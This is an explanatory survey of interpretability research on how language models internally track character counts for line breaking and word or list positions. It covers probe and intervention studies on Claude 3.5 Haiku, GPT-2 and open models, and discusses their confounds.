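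A linear probe on Haiku's residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R-squared of 0.985, even though the model represents the count along more than one direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation.

The two results are compatible. Height increases steadily along a spiral staircase, so height alone shows how far someone has climbed, even though most of the movement is circular. Similarly, a linear probe detects the steady increase but not the rotation. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R-squared of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits. A separate set of probes, trained to identify the exact count, also had a typical error of five.

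The turning lets a head compare the count with the line width. If each were stored along one line, a head could only multiply them. A nearly full line with a count of 49 and a width of 50 would give 2,450, while a line less than half full, with a count of 42 and a width of 100, would give 4,200. No threshold on the product works for both. On a circle, the product of two vectors depends on the angle between them, so it peaks when count and width match, and a small rotation moves the peak to just before the boundary.

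A single circle, however, would not separate nearby counts well enough. With 150 counts spaced evenly around it, counts that differ by eight characters are only 19 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. More dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which makes nearby counts easier to tell apart. A straight line could separate them only by making the vectors for high counts very long, and the rescaling before each layer would undo much of that. Giving every count its own direction would take up 150 dimensions.

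Gurnee and colleagues had started with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress. They write that they didn't yet know to separate character count from line width, and didn't expect the width to appear only at newlines. They made progress with a method that breaks the model's activity into millions of "features" without anyone specifying what to look for. Ten of these were active over overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, which suggested a curve.

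Their interventions give much stronger evidence that the model uses the count than the probes alone could. Removing the count's dimensions from one early layer substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. Removing random dimensions did not have this effect. In the aluminum example, they replaced the average activity for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing just the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

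They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. Some counting heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum text without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly ones that occur in code.

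### Attempts to reproduce the result in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) of T-Tech broke 1,000 documents into lines of at most 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a newline in the right place, and how well a linear probe could read the character count at each layer. The accuracies below for GPT-2 and Gemma-3 are ranges over several model sizes.

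| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best probe R-squared | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 0.49 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 0.36 | 6 |

The count again lies on a curve in the better models, but the results differ from Haiku's. The best layer was never one of the first two, and three dimensions held at least 94% of the variation in every model except GPT-2. The set-up may explain some of these differences. Haiku's texts had many different widths, but here every line had the same 150-character limit, so the characters used and the characters remaining always add up to 150. A probe for the count could therefore be detecting the characters remaining, which Haiku computes later.

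The table also shows that probe scores track behaviour only loosely. The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but the larger one gets far more line breaks right. Gemma-3-4B has a much lower probe score than either, yet the Gemma-3 models do at least as well at the task. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 model reached only 19.7%, far below the much smaller Pythia-410m. The researchers suspect the cause is the training data, particularly how much formatted text it contained. They ran no interventions.

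In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did intervene on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main dimensions of the count at layer 5 sharply increased the model's line-breaking errors. They then trained the model to move its internal counts towards a perfect helix, without scoring its line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task.

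A similar experiment on month arithmetic casts doubt on whether this is direct proof that the model uses the curve. Training on the geometry raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but when the researchers copied only the improved geometry into the original model, accuracy reached just 37.3%. The training must also have changed something outside the dimensions it targeted.

It is less clear how far the pattern extends beyond character counts. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in three open models, using bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found nearly one-dimensional arrangements for bracket depth and table columns, two or three dimensions for indentation, and no clear order for number size. In the smallest model, however, bracket depths 2 to 10 have almost identical average vectors and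 only depth 0 stands apart, so the main dimension may mostly record whether the text is inside a bracket. They also altered three dimensions and measured how much worse a probe did. They acknowledge that this locates the information but doesn't test whether the model's output depends on it.

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), though two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a set length that end in a given word. Three heads in layer 18 responded more strongly as the end approached. These heads compare position with target length using two aligned curves, as Haiku's boundary heads do.

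The model can also infer the target. The researchers showed it two random strings of 30 to 50 characters, then replaced the activity at the end of each with activity from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that a third string would end at roughly the shorter length. When they searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output signals an approaching end, they found tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences and the cells of plain-text tables, which the puzzle's readers had guessed in 2023. For these examples, the only evidence is a probe's response, because the researchers intervened only on the set-length sentences and the random strings.

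## Does GPT-2 keep track of which word it is in?

A model has to count characters to break lines. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda asked whether GPT-2 Small also counts words, and so represents internally that a token belongs to, say, the third word of a sentence.

The idea came from earlier work on how the model picks a name. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. Other heads carry this record to the end of the sentence, where it makes a last group of heads attend less to John, so they attend to Mary and copy that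 name.

The record consists of a token signal (which name to avoid) and a position signal (which place to avoid). To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the middle heads' output with those heads' output on altered sentences. They then measured Mary's score minus John's, which is normally about 3.55. The result was roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, where each signal counts as 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is reversed. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so John scores higher than Mary.

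"Position" here can't mean the token's absolute position, because taking the signal from sentences with longer openings left the score difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). Wang and colleagues expected "position" to be the distance between the two Johns, but said their answer was incomplete. Variengien later pointed out to Nanda that the signal can be moved between differently worded prompts, even when the names are at different token positions. Nanda took "position" to mean whether a name comes first or second in the prompt.

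### The hypothesis and the experiment

Nanda generalised this into what he calls emergent positional embeddings. GPT-2 might work out positions that are more useful to it than a token's absolute position, such as "fourth word in the sentence" or "third sentence in the paragraph". For example, an attention head that needs to find the start of the previous word must look three tokens back from " architecture" in " dram|at|isation| architecture", but only one token back from " apple" in " help| apple". The number of tokens varies, but the target is always one word back. Such records would also be compact, since one bit is enough to distinguish the first name from the second, while picking out one name from a thousand takes about ten bits.

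To test the idea, Nanda and Gurnee gave GPT-2 Small a fixed opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random lowercase English words. The opening was a sentence about the Declaration of Independence, then a newline and the word "When". They included filler because a model's activity at the first few positions is often odd, and a newline to mark a fresh start. For each random word, they first chose a length of one, two or three tokens with equal probability, then a word of that length.

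They took the residual stream after layer 3, a third of the way through the model, at the last token of each word. They trained a logistic regression probe on 10,000 of these vectors to predict which of the seven words the token belonged to, then tested it on 2,560 new prompts (17,920 words). The training prompts used 80% of the dictionary and the test prompts used the other 20%, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising particular words.

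The evidence is a plot of the probe's guesses, broken down by the true word and the absolute position, with no accuracy figure. Even at a fixed position, the guesses shift towards the true word. Nanda's example compares second and third words that both end four tokens after the opening. (The post labels the positions 22 and 23, which must be a slip.) The probe mostly guesses "second" for the second words and "third" for the third words. The separation is clear for early words and much weaker for later ones, though still visibly better than chance.

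### How much could position alone explain?

Because Nanda's design is unbalanced, position alone can produce part of this pattern. His example, in which a word ends at the fourth token after the opening, shows how much. Any particular sequence of two word lengths has a probability of 1/9, any sequence of three has 1/27, and any sequence of four has 1/81.

| Word ending at the fourth token | Possible word lengths | Probability | Share, from position alone | Share if the token begins with a space | Share if it doesn't |
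|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1+3, 2+2, 3+1 | 27/81 | 73% | 56% | 86% |
| Third | 1+1+2, 1+2+1, 2+1+1 | 9/81 | 24% | 37.5% | 14% |
| Fourth | 1+1+1+1 | 1/81 | 3% | 6% | 0% |

The last two columns matter because the embedding already shows whether a token begins with a space. If the last token of a word begins with a space, the word is only one token long. This leaves more room for earlier words, and the third word's share rises from 24% to 37.5%. Position plus this one feature therefore shifts the guesses in the right direction without any counting.

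It probably doesn't shift them far enough. "Second" is the best guess in every column of the table, so an ideal probe limited to these two clues would never answer "third" at this position. A badly fitted probe could answer "third" whenever the token begins with a space. It would then be right for two-thirds of both the second and third words, which looks a bit like Nanda's plot. But this would lower the accuracy at this position from 73% to 65%, so training should discourage it. The plot also shows a few guesses of "first" here, an impossible answer if words have at most three tokens, so the probe evidently wasn't making perfect use of position.

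The missing accuracy figure would have helped show whether GPT-2 counts words. Guessing the most likely of the seven words at each position would be right 55% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing at random. Also using the exact length of the last word raises this to 64%. A probe accuracy of 60% would therefore be no evidence of counting, but a probe would need information about the earlier words to reach 90%.

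### Reading a count or computing one?

Even a high score wouldn't show that the model uses the probe's directions. Nanda describes an alternative in which the model has no record of word number. Some heads, for unrelated reasons, might attend strongly to the last full stop and slightly to every token since. They would pick up the "begins with a space" direction in proportion to how many of those tokens start a word, and the probe could recover the word number from the strength of that direction.

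Nanda replies that this would explain correct guesses for the first and last words but not for the ones between. But a single direction can identify every word in the sequence, because logistic regression gives each word its own score and picks the highest. Suppose the strength along that direction is x and the score for word k is kx − k²/2. At x = 2, the first three words score 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the regression picks the second. At x = 3, words two to four score 4, 4.5 and 4, so it picks the third.

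A balanced dataset would remove the simpler explanations. Nanda suggests comparing prompts whose words have 3 and 1 tokens with prompts whose words have 1, 2 and 1. Both end at the fourth token with a one-token word, so a probe can't use absolute position or the last token's space to tell them apart, and would score 50% if it had nothing else to use. He also suggests using random tokens that don't form words, some with leading spaces and some without. If the probe works equally well on those, the model is tracking spaces rather than words.

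Researchers can measure the confound in an unbalanced dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this by training a second probe on labels shuffled among the examples at each position, so that it can learn only how common each label is at each position. In Nanda's experiment, this second probe should score about 55%, and any accuracy the real probe had above that would come from information beyond position.

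Researchers would have to change the record to show that the model uses it. Nanda proposes finding heads that follow word boundaries, such as one that attends to the first token of the previous word, and checking whether ablating the probe's directions changes their attention. However, a head could find the start of the current word without any word count, by attending to tokens with leading spaces and favouring nearby ones.

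*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports this type of test for a running count of items in a list. The count was readable at every depth in six open models. In three of them, shifting the count at every item position, from the middle layers onward, moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per item of shift. Random shifts of the same size had little effect. In the other three models, shifting the count didn't move the answer, although the count was just as readable.

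### Nanda's guess at the mechanism

Nanda suspects that a head counts words from a nearby anchor, such as a full stop or newline. In his sketch, the head gives the anchor an attention score of 3, each token that begins with a space a score of 1, and all other tokens no attention. The head copies only the "begins with a space" direction, so the anchor adds nothing to its output. An MLP layer then turns the strength of that output into a separate direction for each word number.

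Attention scores become weights through exponentials, so after n words the fraction of attention on word-starting tokens is n/(n + e²), or about n/(n + 7.4). This is 0.12 after one word and 0.21 after two, a difference of 0.09. The difference falls to 0.04 between the sixth and seventh words and to 0.01 between the twentieth and twenty-first. The count therefore becomes less precise farther from the anchor, so Nanda expects a model to represent "third word in the fifth sentence" but not "98th word". Gurnee and colleagues found similar newline anchors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though those help count characters.

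Nanda's probe got worse for later words, as the sketch predicts, but so would a probe that reads only position. The first word has few possible positions, while those of later words spread out and overlap. In his design, choosing the most likely word for each position would correctly identify 100% of first words but only 37% of sixth words. Accuracy would rise to 59% for the seventh and last word because it has a neighbour on only one side.

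### The student replication

In early 2024, Baldwin and Newkirk repeated the experiment for a course at Northwestern University, using ten random words instead of seven. They labelled every token, not just the last token of each word. Their probe, described in *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, was about 75% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Layers 3 and 4 gave the best results, so Nanda's arbitrary choice of layer was a good one.

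The score is hard to interpret because they didn't balance for position either. They drew their words from the 10,000 most common in English, many of which are single tokens. If every word were a single token, a probe could score 100% from position alone. Accuracy also varied from word to word as it would if the probe relied on position. The probe identified 99.6% of tokens in the first word, 45% in the seventh, 41% in the ninth, and 80% in the tenth and last.

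Baldwin and Newkirk's extension to natural text is more informative. They used passages of several sentences from presidential speeches and from the Brown corpus, a collection of American prose. Some sentences had over 100 words, so they divided the word numbers into groups of roughly equal size. With ten groups, the probe was 63% accurate on the Brown corpus and 45% on the speeches. A probe on GPT-2 Medium did slightly better. A probe on a randomly initialised model did no better than guessing, so the results on the trained models didn't come just from finding patterns in noise.

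In a passage with several sentences, a token's position in the prompt is a much weaker guide to its position in the sentence, so the probe must have been using something that restarts with each sentence. It wasn't just reacting to full stops, because the direction for the start of a sentence responded at real sentence openings but not after the initials in "George R. R. Martin". However, the model could be tracking the number of tokens since the sentence began, which rises with the number of words. Nanda had suggested balancing for position within the sentence for this reason, but Baldwin and Newkirk didn't do so. They also left interventions to future work.

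### "First name" turned out to mean "before 'and'"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the name-picking circuit directly in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a project that Nanda proposed and co-supervised. They broke the output of GPT-2 Small's attention layers into features, each meant to respond to one recognisable pattern. In layer 5, they found three features whose removal noticeably hurt the choice of name. All three respond to a repeated name, depending on whether the name first appeared before or after the word "and".

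They then tested this reading without using the features. They took the relevant attention output from sentences that had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". Relative to setting the output to zero, this preserved 93% of the score difference between the two names. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% was preserved. A general "second name in the sentence" label should not depend on the word that joins the names, so Kissane and colleagues rejected that explanation, which they attributed to Nanda's post.

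This also explains why the signal could be moved between prompts. All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the two names with "and", so the first name is always the name before "and". The remaining 43% may come from a weaker record of order, or from the model treating "alongside" partly as it treats "and". But the example that inspired the hypothesis no longer supports it. The word-position results came from a different experiment, so they are unaffected.

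### Order in lists of facts

Nanda also wondered whether models track the nth item in a list, and there is much better evidence for this version of his idea. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. One of their examples states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. A second text states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, then asks what Ann loves.

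The researchers copied the activity at the final token of the second text into the model's run on the first. If that activity means "look in the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If it means "look for Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie". In lists of 20 groups, order almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Errors in the middle tended to fall on neighbouring groups, and the models relied more on the other two methods there.

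On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the model's answers, a rule of always answering from the copied position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for assuming that every answer was equally likely. A combination of all three methods, with a position signal that blurs in the middle, scored 0.95. Nanda's account of anchors predicts that the signal blurs away from the start, but doesn't explain why it sharpens again near the end.

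These interventions show that the models use position in the list, which Nanda's probe could not show for words. But they don't fully separate order from token position, because both texts follow the same template and the second pair is in about the same place in each. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences between the groups, the same three methods still described the model well at first. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except in the first group.

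*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) proposes a more explicit version for stated facts. If a text says that Alice eats the apple and Bob eats the pear, a question about Bob moves the model's state to an address meaning "second fact", and the text determines what is stored there. The "ordinal vector" is the average change in the model's state between questions about two places in the order. It is calculated from texts with different words and then used to steer the model, so it has to work without information about particular names or foods. This is similar to "second name in the sentence", except that the unit is a fact rather than a word.

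Other work is related to the hypothesis but does not test it. *The Position Curse* (2026) examines whether models, including Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.4, can find list items by position, and reports that they struggle with the last few. It measures the models' answers, not their internal records of position. In summer 2024, participants in Nanda's MATS training spent a few days studying the vectors that GPT-2 Small adds for absolute position, which the model is given and does not have to work out. They found about 50 position features among some 24,000, most of them covering a range of positions.

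*Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) does use Nanda's term. Gibson found that GPT-2's position vectors have fairly constant lengths after the first 100 tokens, which limits how much the rescaling before each layer mixes position with content. For example, a token vector of length 4 and a position vector of length 3 at right angles always add to length 5, so rescaling shrinks the token's part equally at every position. Gibson expects any emergent embeddings for sentences or paragraphs to have constant lengths for the same reason, but he didn't look for them.

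In *how far apart does a model think its tokens are*, a small model learns how far each character should advance the position, instead of always counting one step. It learned 2.12 steps for a newline and about 1.18 for common punctuation marks. This fits Nanda's view that raw token positions are an awkward unit for a model, although the post cautions against reading much into differences between individual characters in such a small, poorly optimised model.
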